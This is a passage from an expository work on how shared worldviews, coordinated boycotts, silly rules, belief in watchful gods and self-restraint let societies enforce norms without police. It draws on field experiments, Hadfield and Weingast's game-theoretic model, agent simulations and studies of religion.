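These rates are much higher than those in the stations, partly because people were often reporting wrongs done to themselves by friends, relatives or colleagues. Confrontation was much rarer when strangers had wronged other strangers. The survey also counted gossip as minor as telling one's husband about a rude driver, which does the driver no harm. Molho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reactions they recorded may not have harmed the offender.

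Victims and observers wanted to punish about equally, but victims were much more likely to confront the offender. Observers therefore seem to hold back for reasons other than indifference. People were also more willing to confront offenders they valued, whose future behaviour matters more to them, and those they had power over. They were more likely to gossip about more powerful offenders or keep their distance from them.

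A self-policing society would therefore have trouble punishing its powerful members unless gossip about them led people to act together, as in the model where punishers wait for enough support. The Dutch survey did not track what happened to the gossip.

### Whether graver wrongs draw more punishment

A shared worldview can replace police only if the people who hold it are willing to act against serious offences as well as petty ones. In the laboratory, people spend more on punishing worse behaviour. Balafoutas and colleagues calculate from Fehr and Gächter's results that players spent more than twice as much on punishing large offences as on small ones. If the same had been true in Cologne, they would have expected over half of passengers to confront a woman who threw down a whole bag of rubbish.

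The table above shows that passengers were no more likely to confront her over the bag than over a single cup. They considered the bag worse and said she deserved a stronger reprimand, but they also expected more trouble from her. Among people who said the littering would bother them but that they would do nothing, 54% gave fear of retaliation as a reason for the cup and 67% for the bag. Withholding help carries no such risk, but people were no more likely to do that over the bag either, because most who would refuse to help over the bag would already refuse over the cup.

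In the Dutch survey, when people judged an act to be more wrong, they gossiped more and were more likely to avoid the offender, but they were slightly less likely to confront the offender. Fear of retaliation is again a plausible reason, since someone who has done something terrible may well harm a person who confronts them.

These findings count against the idea that stronger moral disapproval makes people braver. They don't rule out that committed believers punish more than lukewarm ones, because the researchers compared worse acts with milder ones, not people with stronger and weaker convictions. A person who thinks God or history is on her side might care less about being hit. But dropping even a whole bag of litter is a mild offence, and a lone punisher would face more danger from a thief or a violent man. Balafoutas and colleagues see this as a reason why societies develop pooled punishment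 and formal institutions.

### Learning how to react

Bystanders may keep quiet out of fear, but also because they think scolding a stranger would be bad manners. Such a belief about how to respond to rule-breaking is a metanorm. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 57 societies by Eriksson and others (2021) on which reactions to an offence people find appropriate. People in Canada and the United States generally thought it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish. In 26 of the 57 countries, people favoured a verbal confrontation.

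Most of the field experiments took place in Western Europe, so they may underestimate how often people speak up elsewhere. The survey suggests that people might enforce norms more often if they came to think that reacting was proper, even if their view of the offence didn't change.

Désilets and colleagues tested whether people learn such metanorms by watching others. They asked 314 adults in Quebec to imagine witnessing 17 offences, such as a parent swearing at a daycare centre, and to choose a reaction to each. At first, participants chose to do nothing in 73% of cases, to gossip in 12%, to make a derogatory remark in 10% and to avoid the person in 5%.

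The participants then saw how 22 other people had reacted to 22 different offences. The researchers had selected these reactions so that 15 of the 22 were gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, everyone went through the original 17 offences again.

Each group then chose the reaction it had seen most often slightly more than before. The estimated chance of choosing it over doing nothing rose by 3.4 percentage points for gossip (from 2.6% to 6.0%), 1.4 points for avoidance and 0.6 points for confrontation. The statistical model behind these estimates adjusts for how inappropriate participants found each offence, which is why they start lower than the raw shares. Gossip rose by only about one point in the groups that had mostly seen other reactions, so participants were not simply becoming harsher the second time. The evidence for avoidance and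 confrontation is weaker, because the rise in each was significantly larger than the rise in only one of the two comparison groups.

Since participants had not seen anyone react to those 17 offences, they must have picked up a general idea of how people respond and applied it. Models in which people copy the majority depend on something like this, although a shift of one to three points after 22 examples is small. The experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show whether years among neighbours who all react in the same way would have a much larger effect, or whether the shift would fade within a day.

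Participants became somewhat more willing to punish, but on average their ratings of how inappropriate the offences were did not change. However, when participants switched from doing nothing to punishing an offence, they rated that offence about a quarter of a point worse on a seven-point scale. It isn't clear whether this harsher view led them to punish or resulted from their decision to do so.

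The researchers recruited the participants through Facebook, and 293 of the 314 were women. Nearly all were white, and they averaged 18 years of education. Their choices were hypothetical, and the gap between behaviour in the laboratory and in the Athens subway gives reason to doubt that all of them would have made that derogatory remark. The study also had no group that watched others do nothing. Someone who moves to a city where nobody reacts to offences might learn to ignore them just as readily, and enforcement collapses in the models through this kind of learning.

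## How a shared scheme of right and wrong coordinates punishers

People disagree about whether a late delivery is cheating or a joke is an insult. Most models of punishment leave out such disagreement and assume that everyone recognises an offence when they see one. In Axelrod's games, for instance, a player either breaks the norm or doesn't, and no witness disputes it. Hadfield and Weingast built their 2012 model around this disagreement to find out whether people could still punish together without a state.

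### Two buyers and one seller

The model has one seller and two buyers, who deal with each other over and over again. To make it concrete, call the seller a miller and the buyers Anna and Ben, two bakers. A delivery of flour is worth 10 to a baker, who pays 7 for it in advance. Supplying it properly costs the miller 4, so he makes 3 on each honest sale. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

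Sometimes the miller can save the 4 by cutting corners at one baker's expense. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the baker. Anna bakes for a dawn market, so late flour is worthless to her, but Ben doesn't mind waiting a day or two. Neither the miller nor the other baker can find out at a reasonable cost what a particular baker would object to. In each period, there is a 10% chance for each baker that the miller could gain by doing something that baker would consider cheating.

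Nobody can fine or arrest the miller. A baker can only skip a purchase, and neither baker cares what happens to the other. If everyone values a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now, losing one future sale costs the miller 2.7 and losing two costs him 5.4. Cheating saves him 4, so only a boycott by both bakers deters him.

A plan for both bakers to boycott the miller whenever either feels cheated has two flaws. First, a boycott won't recover the money Anna has already lost, and she still expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 from the next delivery, so she would do better to keep buying, and the miller knows it. Second, Ben and the miller must know what Anna considers cheating. If she announces it only after each delivery, the miller can't know beforehand what to avoid.

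Hadfield and Weingast add a third party that classifies acts as wrongful or not but has no power to enforce anything. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or, in this case, the village elders.

1. Each baker decides whether to buy, and pays.
2. The miller learns whether he has a chance to cut corners, and decides whether to take it.
3. Both bakers see what he delivered to each of them.
4. A baker who feels cheated complains publicly.
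5. The elders announce whether the act was wrongful.
6. If it was, both bakers refuse to buy in the next period and then return to normal.

Everyone can work out from the elders' past rulings how they would rule on a new case, so the miller can tell in advance which shortcuts would lose him two sales.

The rulings also have to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Suppose the elders told each baker privately that the miller had done wrong. Anna wouldn't know whether Ben had heard. Even if she found out that he had, she might worry that he would keep buying because he was unsure about her. A baker who boycotts alone gives up 2 and doesn't deter the miller. An announcement in the village square removes this doubt, because each baker can see the other listening.

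### Why a buyer joins the boycott

When the miller cheats Anna, Ben loses nothing, and he loses 2 if he skips a purchase to punish the miller. He still joins the boycott because doing so protects him from being cheated later. Nobody else can see whether the elders' rulings still suit him, so they judge by his behaviour. If he keeps buying after the elders have condemned the miller, Anna and the miller conclude that he has stopped supporting the scheme. Anna then has no reason to boycott in future, and the miller can safely cheat either of them.

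Under Axelrod's metanorm, people also punish those who fail to punish a violator. In the boycott model, nobody has to punish Ben for staying out, because he loses his own protection when the boycott breaks down. He also doesn't need a sense of fairness or loyalty to Anna to join.

Whether the protection is worth a missed purchase depends on how far the elders agree with Ben. The elders would also condemn a share *r* of the acts that Ben would count as cheating him. V is the value of the good, P is its price, θ is the chance in each period that the miller could gain by cheating Ben, and δ is Ben's patience (0.9 in the example). The condition for joining follows from his payoffs.

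1. If nothing deters the miller, Ben expects (1 − θ)V − P in each period.
2. If the threat of a boycott deters every act the elders would condemn, the miller cheats Ben only in the cases they would let pass. Ben then expects [1 − (1 − *r*)θ]V − P.
3. The difference, *r*θV, is what the scheme is worth to him in each period.
4. He receives this from the next period onwards. In today's terms, the total is *r*θV × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals *r*θV × δ/(1 − δ).
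5. Boycotting costs him one purchase, worth (1 − θ)V − P.

He gains by joining if the total in step 4 is at least as large as the cost in step 5. Rearranged, this gives Hadfield and Weingast's condition:

*r* ≥ (1 − δ)[(1 − θ)V − P] / (δθV)

With V = 10, P = 7 and θ = 0.1, the missed purchase is a loss of 2, and complete protection would be worth 1 per period. The table shows how much agreement Ben needs at different levels of patience.

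| Patience (δ) | Smallest *r* at which Ben joins |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 (impossible) |

Since *r* can't exceed 1, even a scheme that perfectly matches a buyer's own judgement isn't good enough for him if his patience is 0.5. Much the same is true of people who expect to move away soon or who badly need flour today.

If Ben is patient, however, he will join even if the elders would dismiss more than three-quarters of his complaints. A society can therefore coordinate punishment without fully sharing a worldview. Its members can still disagree about right and wrong, as long as they act on the same verdicts and each prefers those verdicts to having none.

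The *r* Ben needs also depends on θ, which measures how often the miller would have something to gain by cheating. If θ is 0.2, Ben needs an *r* of only about 0.06. If θ is 0.05, he needs 0.56, and below 0.03 no scheme is worth supporting. Because θ doesn't fall when the miller stops cheating, the scheme avoids the flaw in the metanorms game, where enforcement decayed once offences became rare. The scheme would be in danger only if the bakers came to underestimate θ, as they might well do after a generation of honest millers.

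### Getting started, and larger groups

The condition above describes a boycott that people already expect, and starting one is harder. Suppose the bakers have never boycotted anyone, and Anna goes first to show that she will act on the elders' rulings. She skips one purchase alone and a second together with Ben, and the miller takes the threat seriously only after the second. The two purchases are worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 to her, and complete protection from the third period onwards is worth 8.1. She therefore needs an *r* of at least 0.47, about twice what Ben needs to follow her. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he will follow, she needs 0.94.

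Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can exist, but leave open whether one will arise. In a later review, they say they do not yet know how to build one where none exists. Their proof also depends on everyone already expecting the others to follow the elders. If the bakers expected nobody to boycott, neither would gain by boycotting alone, and the elders could issue rulings for years without effect.

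Because the model has only two buyers, each is indispensable, and the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise. In a town with a thousand customers, Ben could buy his flour as usual without anyone noticing, and so enjoy the protection without contributing to it. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this problem, but they expect the result to hold where few enough people face each decision that one person's absence changes what the others believe. That might be true of a trade association or a parish, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a city unless people mostly deal with each other in small circles.

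### What the scheme has to be like

Each buyer joins only if the scheme serves him well enough and he can predict how others will apply it. Hadfield and Weingast use these two conditions to derive features of the scheme that legal philosophers usually defend on moral grounds.

The scheme must be general, so that people can reason from known rulings to new cases. If people had only a list of past verdicts with no visible principle behind them, the miller could not tell whether his next shortcut would count as wrong, and Ben could not tell whether the elders would protect him in a situation that only he can foresee. The scheme must also be stable, because Ben gives up a purchase today in return for protection later. That protection is worth less to him if the elders might reverse themselves next year.

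Openness matters because the elders can't know in advance what each baker needs. Anna must be able to explain in public why late flour ruins her, with some hope that the ruling will take her explanation into account. The scheme must also be impersonal, meaning that anyone who applies it correctly to the same facts reaches the same answer. If the verdict depended on which elder heard the case, or on whether the miller was that elder's cousin, neither baker could predict what the other would do.

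These are practical requirements, so they protect only the people whose help is needed to enforce the scheme. If a boycott by Anna and Ben is enough to deter the miller, the elders can ignore a third customer. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of two buyers from the elite and one peasant, where their result allows a scheme under which harming the peasant is never wrongful.

### Classical Athens

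Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC separated judging from enforcing to an unusual degree. The city had no public prosecutor and no police force that investigated crimes. For many serious offences, any citizen could bring the charge, even if the offence had not harmed him. Both sides spoke in public before several hundred ordinary citizens chosen by lot. A man who won a private lawsuit generally had to collect the money himself. Some offenders lost their civic rights and could no longer enter the marketplace or the assembly. Keeping them out depended largely on other citizens recognising them and acting.

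The Athenian system fits much of the model. Hundreds of jurors gave their verdict in front of a crowd, so it soon became common knowledge, and litigants could put their own reasoning to the court. The city also displayed written laws in public. The system fits less well on predictability. Jurors gave no reasons for their votes and earlier verdicts did not bind them, so a citizen could know the law and still be unsure how a jury would apply it.

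Athenians also had motives that the bakers lack. Some prosecutors stood to receive part of the fine, and others were attacking a political rival. The city also had officials. Magistrates prepared cases for trial, and a board called the Eleven ran the prison and supervised executions. Athens is therefore better evidence that a public scheme of classification can reduce the need for central enforcement than that it can eliminate that need. Only adult male citizens could sit on juries, and the law gave women, slaves and resident foreigners far less protection, as one would expect if the scheme did not rely on them to enforce it.

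### How well an ideology does the job

Most ideologies are general. Someone who has learned that all private trade exploits workers can classify a market stall she has never seen as exploitative, and can guess that her comrades will do the same. Many ideologies also cover almost every area of life, from wages to table manners.

Shared worldviews vary more in stability. A political party can reverse its line in a week, leaving supporters unsure whether what was an offence last month still is one, while a scripture hardly changes in a thousand years. Openness is often the weakest point, because a believer whose grievance has no place in the doctrine can't get a hearing for it and may become a suspect for raising it. Followers usually consider the doctrine impersonal, holding that any honest reader would reach the same conclusions, but the leaders who settle doubtful cases often have an interest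 in the answer.

By Hadfield and Weingast's reasoning, a closed or erratic ideology should lose its punishers one by one as they find that it no longer serves them. But the bakers in their model face no penalty if they stop punishing. If believers also punish those who fail to punish, as in Boyd and Richerson's model, such an ideology can survive, but it has to rely more on its followers' fear of one another.

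In the model, the elders rule only on complaints from a baker who feels cheated, so they never condemn an act that its supposed victim doesn't mind. But many ideologies forbid acts that have no victim, such as eating certain foods or reading certain books. Punishing such acts burdens the punisher and protects nobody directly, so the condition for joining doesn't explain why people would punish them.

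### Rival interpreters

General principles often support more than one answer. Hadfield and Weingast therefore argue that a shared scheme needs an institution that can settle doubtful cases, which they call an authoritative steward. They suggest that this is why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court. On this account, a society that polices itself through a shared worldview can do without police but still needs an interpreter that everyone follows. The role requires no force, so a council of scholars, a newspaper or conceivably an AI system could fill it.

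Suppose Ben starts to follow a travelling preacher who interprets the village's customs differently from the elders. Anna gains by taking part in the boycott only if it covers at least 22% of the acts that would wrong her. The elders condemn 28% of those acts, and the preacher agrees with them in three-quarters of the cases they condemn. Only acts that both authorities condemn now lead to a full boycott, so Anna's protection drops to 21%. She no longer gains by taking part, even though neither baker has become more selfish or more tolerant of cheating.

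She also has trouble interpreting what Ben does. When everyone follows the same elders, a baker who keeps buying has evidently given up on the scheme. Once there are two interpreters, he may have given up, or he may be following the other one. If Anna assumes he has given up after a single failure, the first disagreement ends the boycott for good. If she is more patient, she has to bear the losses from several failed boycotts before she knows whether he has. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that buyers could tolerate some of this ambiguity, perhaps within narrow limits, but they haven't proved it.

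In a larger community, each interpreter might have enough followers to organise an effective boycott. If one group boycotts those who sell on a holy day and the other boycotts those who refuse to, the miller could be in trouble whatever he does. This may help explain why ideological movements often treat a rival interpreter as worse than an ordinary offender. Members still agree that theft is wrong after someone steals, but a rival interpreter makes them unsure what their neighbours will punish.

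People also have to work out which interpreter the others follow. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes a way for simulated agents to learn this. The agents receive plain-language descriptions of what others do and punish, and of what various institutions declare acceptable. Each agent weights each institution by how well its rulings match the community's own judgements. In one test the only institution had no authority, and the agent learned to disobey it when more neighbours ignored it. Authority in this simulation comes entirely from what others do, as it does for the elders. A newcomer to a community split evenly between two interpreters would get much less guidance from watching the neighbours.

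### What pointless rules are good for

Many societies punish people for breaking rules that seem to protect nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) calls these "silly rules", but stresses that they are not silly to those who follow them. Its example comes from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of the arrows, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The one man who made very long arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

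Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules help people find out whether their neighbours still enforce norms. In their model, some members of a group punish violations and others never do, and at first nobody knows how many punish. A potential offender obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Members learn from each encounter, and they can leave if they decide the group has too few punishers to protect them.

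Encounters that involve an important rule, such as a ban on theft, are risky because a member suffers a loss if the bystander is not a punisher. Encounters over a silly rule provide the same information without that risk. Suppose a newcomer starts with the same uncertainty as someone who has met three punishers and three non-punishers. If she then sees four encounters over important rules, all with punishers, her estimate of the share of punishers rises from 50% to 70% (7 out of 10). If the group has silly rules that produce four extra encounters for every important one, she sees 20 encounters in the same time. If punishers are present in all of them, her estimate rises to 88% (23 out of 26).

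More silly rules are always better when people lose nothing by showing that they are willing to punish. Otherwise, the advantage depends on how much they lose. In simulations of 1,000 groups at a time, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when this loss was greatest but survived when it was smaller. When the loss was small enough, groups with silly rules coped better with a false alarm, in which members wrongly came to believe that punishers had become scarce. They also broke up sooner when punishers really had become too scarce for membership to be worthwhile, because people noticed the shortage earlier.

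Members of a large community could thus learn from the enforcement of a dress code what Anna learns from watching Ben. If people still frown at a bare head, they probably still object to theft. This inference fails if different people enforce the two rules, or if people enforce the dress code but leave thieves alone because confronting them is dangerous. The field experiments on littering give some reason to worry about the second problem, since people held back more when they feared the offender.

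In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that practice may be a second benefit. They placed eight software agents at a time in a simulated field of berries. The agents started with no knowledge of rules or punishment and learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to work out which berry had harmed them.

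An agent could also fire a beam at another agent. Normally, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules.

- With no rules, agents had to learn about the poison from their own experience.
- With one useful taboo, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
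- With an additional pointless taboo, the same thing happened to agents that ate a certain harmless berry.

The useful taboo made the agents better off overall, even after the losses from punishment, because a prompt penalty is easier to learn from than a delayed illness. Adding the pointless taboo made them better off still. Köster and colleagues argue that agents must learn to avoid each berry separately, but spotting a marked offender and hitting it with the beam is the same task for every taboo. The second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise on, so they became competent punishers sooner, and others then learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry.

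In the simulation, as with Hadfield and Weingast's elders, a single scheme marks offenders and ordinary agents punish them. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but enforcement was up to the citizens. However, the researchers fixed the taboos in advance and gave every agent the same view of who had broken them, so agents could not disagree about offences. They also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, which removed the second-order free-rider problem.

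The agents also had to learn everything from scratch, and the result is possible only because enforcement in the simulation is a skill that takes training, as Köster and colleagues point out in their summary. An adult who already knows how to scold a stranger may gain little from more practice. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier version of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) reported better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. If people learn enforcement in a similar way, pointless rules would help children and recent converts most. The adults whom Désilets and colleagues tested in Quebec did carry a way of reacting over to new offences, but the effect was small.

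In the simulation, this practice helped agents enforce a rule that the researchers had made useful, but the explanation doesn't require the rule to be useful. Agents that had learned to punish anyone who changed colour would also punish those who ate the most nourishing berry if eating it changed their colour. Similarly, a movement that trains its members on rules about greetings and dress may be preparing them to enforce whatever it forbids next.

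## How belief leads people to restrain themselves

A shop assistant who is alone with the till can take money without anyone seeing. His neighbours may strongly agree that stealing is wrong, but they can't punish a theft they never hear about. A society without police therefore has to rely on the assistant to restrain himself. He might do so because he doesn't want to steal, because he feels bound by what his colleagues do and expect of him, or because he thinks God is watching.

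### Following a norm for its own sake

Internalisation is the process of coming to follow a norm for its own sake, even when no one is watching. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives two common examples of such behaviour: tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again, and jumping into a river to save a drowning person.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe others want them to follow it too. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) contrasts social norms with moral norms, which many philosophers and psychologists think people follow unconditionally.

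Someone can follow a norm conditionally without being afraid. A woman alone on a night tram may pay her fare because she believes that other passengers pay and thinks it fair that they expect the same of her. Unlike a passenger who has internalised the norm, she might stop paying if she learned that others don't.

| What changes | Has internalised the norm | Follows it on Bicchieri's conditions | Only fears a fine |
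| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The city withdraws its inspectors | Pays | Pays while she thinks others do and expect her to | Stops paying |
| She learns that most passengers have stopped paying | Pays | Stops paying | Pays while there are inspectors |
| She learns that nobody minds any more | Pays | Stops paying | Pays while there are inspectors |

A society that relies on conditional norms can lose them quickly, even because of a false rumour that everyone else is cheating. Internalised norms would survive the rumour, but harmful ones would be hard to get rid of for the same reason.

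People probably have mixed motives for following norms. Gonzalez-Cabrera treats intrinsic motivation as a matter of degree, which one could measure by how much a person's compliance changes when outside rewards change. Good behaviour in an anonymous experiment doesn't prove that the motivation is intrinsic. Heyes points out that people who pay to punish a stranger in such an experiment may wrongly believe they will meet the stranger again, or may want to impress the experimenters.

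### How children come to want to obey

The philosophers Sripada and Stich proposed that humans inherit mental machinery specifically for norms. It learns the local rules and makes people want to obey them and punish those who don't. Heyes argues that early norm-following needs only general learning processes, which humans share with many other animals. One of her examples is a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room.

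1. The child stands and gets a smile, or sees another child get one.
2. With repetition, standing up becomes a habit that she would find hard to break.
3. Because the physical feeling of standing up has so often come with a reward, the feeling itself becomes pleasant.
4. She now stands without expecting any praise, because she enjoys doing it.

Heyes explains early enforcement in a similar way. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child may be friendly to someone who acts in the usual way and hostile to someone who doesn't. In one kind of experiment, three-year-olds watch an adult move an object, then protest loudly when a puppet moves it differently. A child could protest without having any idea of a rule or meaning to change what the puppet does.

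Other studies that Heyes reviews suggest people confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. This weakens the contrast with Bicchieri's account. If children come to value a norm partly because it is common, a norm that few people still follow will be hard to pass on, even if those few have fully internalised it.

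Heyes offers her account as a framework for further tests and doesn't claim to have proved it. The puppet experiments fit her account, but they also fit the idea that people inherit mental mechanisms for norms.

A worldview has little to do with these early stages. According to Heyes, children learn to think in terms of rules more gradually, mostly from what adults and other children say about right and wrong, and they also learn guilt, shame and indignation from other people. A child who had learned that she should respect her elders could work out how to treat an adult she met on a train, but the habit of standing up wouldn't be enough. This process doesn't favour useful norms, so if parents praised children every year for helping to burn a tenth of the grain, the children might come to enjoy it.

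### The panopticon

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon, with cells in a ring around a central tower. A guard in the tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners couldn't see whether he was there. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that prisoners in this position would begin to supervise themselves. He thought that schools, factories, hospitals and barracks worked on much the same principle.

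The prisoners may simply be cautious. If a prisoner gains 3 points by breaking a rule and loses 9 if he is punished, he does better to obey as long as he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the guard is looking. The tower can then stand empty most of the time, as long as he doesn't find out. But a prisoner who got away with twenty small offences would start to suspect that it was empty, so the guards would occasionally have to punish somebody visibly.

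Foucault makes the more ambitious claim that the prisoner becomes his own supervisor. As with the tram inspectors, one could test this by telling prisoners that the tower had closed for good and seeing whether they kept obeying the rules. The test would also need a comparison group who had never lived under the tower, since some prisoners may have arrived with the same scruples. Foucault worked mainly from plans, regulations and reformers' writings, which show what the designers hoped for but not how prisoners responded.

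Belief in a god who sees everything could make people restrain themselves as a panopticon does, since believers have no way to check whether he is watching. The belief could do this without a tower or a guard, whereas a panopticon is a tool of central authority because someone has to build it and punish offenders.

### Gods who watch

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues argue that large societies overcame the problem of anonymity through belief in a watching, punishing god. *Religion and Morality* summarises their reasoning. For several thousand years before cameras and identity cards, much of humanity lived among strangers, where a cheat could escape unrecognised. Groups that believed in such a god would have had less cheating, and so would have prospered and spread their beliefs.

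To see whether such beliefs go with honest behaviour, researchers used a game in which nobody could catch a cheat.

1. A participant sits alone with 30 coins, a die with two colours, and two cups. One cup is for himself and the other is for an unknown person of the same religion in a distant village.
2. For each coin, he chooses a cup in his head and rolls the die.
3. If one colour comes up, he must put the coin in the cup he chose. If the other comes up, he must put it in the opposite cup.

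The player makes the choice in his head, so nobody can tell whether he followed the die on any particular roll. Honest players would put about 15 coins in each cup on average, so a group that keeps many more than that must be cheating. In a second version, the coins in what was the player's cup go to a fellow believer in his community instead.

Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues ran this game with 591 people in eight societies for *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016). People who saw their god as watchful and punishing favoured themselves and their neighbours less. *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) extended the sample to 2,228 people, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. The researchers scored each person's belief from 0 to 1 using four yes-or-no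 questions about whether the god could and would watch and punish people.

Going from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the odds that a coin went to the distant believer by 26% when the other cup was the player's own, and by 22% when it was a neighbour's. This is a modest change, since someone who would otherwise have given the distant believer 13 of the 30 coins would give between 14 and 15. The first estimate has an uncertainty range of 6% to 49%, so the gain could be less than half a coin or as much as three.

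Some participants also played a game in which they divided 10 coins however they liked. The same change in belief was associated with giving the distant believer up to 1.25 more coins at the player's own expense, and up to 0.89 more at a neighbour's expense. Believing that the god rewards people had no consistent effect in either game. Similarly, *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes earlier research in which students who thought of God as punitive cheated less on an academic task, while those who thought of him as forgiving cheated more.

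These are correlations, and a strict upbringing might make people both fear God and follow rules. To test for a causal effect, Lang and colleagues reminded randomly chosen participants of the punishing god, in some places by having them play inside a temple. These participants gave no more to distant believers than participants who got no reminder. Lang and colleagues suggest that people without a reminder were already dividing the coins almost equally, which left little room for improvement. That may be right, but their experiment still gives little support to the claim that belief causes people to restrain themselves.

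When people played the die game with one cup for themselves and the other for someone of a different religion, belief in a punishing god made no reliable difference to how honestly they played.

Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used data from the same 15 societies to test whether it matters what the god cares about. Participants had listed things that made their god angry, and the researchers counted how many were wrongs against other people. In a few places, people who listed only such wrongs were about five percentage points more likely to give a coin to the stranger than people who listed none, but even there the data were compatible with almost no effect. Across all the societies, the researchers found no reliable pattern.

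Belief that someone is watching may therefore matter more than the moral content of the doctrine. Another explanation, from Bendixen and colleagues, is that dividing coins between cups may not resemble anything the gods are supposed to care about. They also cite conflicting results from other researchers. Reminders of supernatural punishment led the Ik of Uganda to give more to a needy member of their community, but a study of charitable donations in several communities found no clear link between giving and belief in such punishment.

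### Whether the gods or the large societies came first

In a 2019 analysis of historical societies, published in *Nature*, researchers found that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had passed about a million people. If belief in watchful gods had made large societies possible, the gods should have appeared before those societies grew. The researchers concluded that societies didn't need such gods to become complex, though the belief might later have helped to hold multi-ethnic empires together.

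The analysis had counted moralising gods as absent wherever nothing was known about a society's beliefs. Early societies left fewer written records, so this made the gods seem to arrive later than they may have done. In a 2021 critique that Bendixen and colleagues cite, Beheim and others argued that this treatment of missing data had determined the conclusion. *Nature* retracted the original paper that year. The team behind it later published a revised analysis, which again concluded that societies grew before moralising gods appeared.

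The dispute may rest on a mistaken assumption about small societies. Bendixen and colleagues cite ethnographic surveys and more recent fieldwork in which people in small communities often believed that spirits or gods punish wrongs against others. If so, such beliefs were probably widespread long before large states and would not explain why some societies grew and others didn't. The coin experiments don't depend on how old these beliefs are, since they concern how people behave now.

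### Leaving punishment to God

Someone who expects God to punish wrongdoers may see less reason to punish them himself. In *Outsourcing punishment to God*, Laurin, Shariff and colleagues (2012) tested this with the three-player game in which an outsider can pay to fine someone who shares unfairly. In their main experiment, 55 students each received 10 dollars and played the outsider. Half of them, chosen at random, answered questions about God before the game, and the rest did so afterwards.

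Among students who answered the questions first, those who believed more strongly in a God who controls events spent less on punishing selfish players, while those who described themselves as more religious punished more. Among students who answered the questions afterwards, belief in a controlling God made no difference.

Laurin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 72 Americans how much tax money the state should spend on catching and punishing an executive who had stolen from his company. In a further study with 76 people, those who thought punishment was God's responsibility punished less, but again only if they had just answered questions about that belief. Participants' views on free will and on whether wrongdoers deserve punishment didn't predict how much they punished. This supports the idea that believers punish less because they leave punishment to God, not because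 they are more lenient.

Religiosity and belief in a controlling God usually go together, so separating their effects reliably takes many participants, and the samples are small. The need for a reminder is less of a problem because, as Laurin and colleagues point out, daily life in many places is full of religious symbols and calls to prayer.

Later research partly supports both halves of the pattern. *Outsourcing punishment to karma* reports that people who think about karma punish wrongdoers less. In *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, people who considered religion more important judged that offenders deserved harsher punishment. However, that study measured opinions, not willingness to confront anyone.

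A worldview can therefore make people restrain themselves more and punish one another less. In the earlier example from Axelrod's game, an offender gained 3 points and could expect to lose 3.42 to punishment. Suppose that faith in divine justice makes witnesses half as likely to punish, so that he expects to lose only 1.71. A believer will still obey if he expects God to take more than 1.29 points from him as well. An unbeliever doesn't fear God's punishment, so he can expect to come out 1.29 points ahead by offending, which leaves the faithful more exposed to people who don't share their belief.

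A worldview should discourage peer punishment more if it leaves punishment to God than if it teaches believers that God, or the revolution, acts through them, since they would then feel responsible for punishing wrongdoers themselves. This might be one reason why religiosity made people more punitive while belief in a controlling God made them less so, though Laurin and colleagues don't know why religiosity had this effect.

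Many religions may protect themselves against unbelievers by demanding rituals and sacrifices that someone without faith would find too burdensome to fake. Believers can punish those who refuse. If the community can make sure that everyone fears God, it no longer has to watch for every theft and broken promise. That would explain why a society might be lenient towards ordinary offences and merciless towards heresy. But people can't see what their neighbours believe, so they judge by attendance, dress and prayer, all of which a determined unbeliever can fake.

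## How a norm is enforced by people who do not believe in it

An unbeliever who prays in public to avoid suspicion may also scold neighbours who stay at home. Sociologists call it false enforcement when people who privately reject a norm punish others for breaking it. If enough people do this, a society can enforce the norms of a worldview that hardly any of its members hold.

In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech playwright Václav Havel imagines the manager of a fruit-and-vegetable shop under communism. The manager puts up a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!", which head office sent him with the onions and carrots. He has hardly thought about whether workers should unite, and his customers don't read the sign. He displays it because everyone does, and because refusing could get him into trouble.

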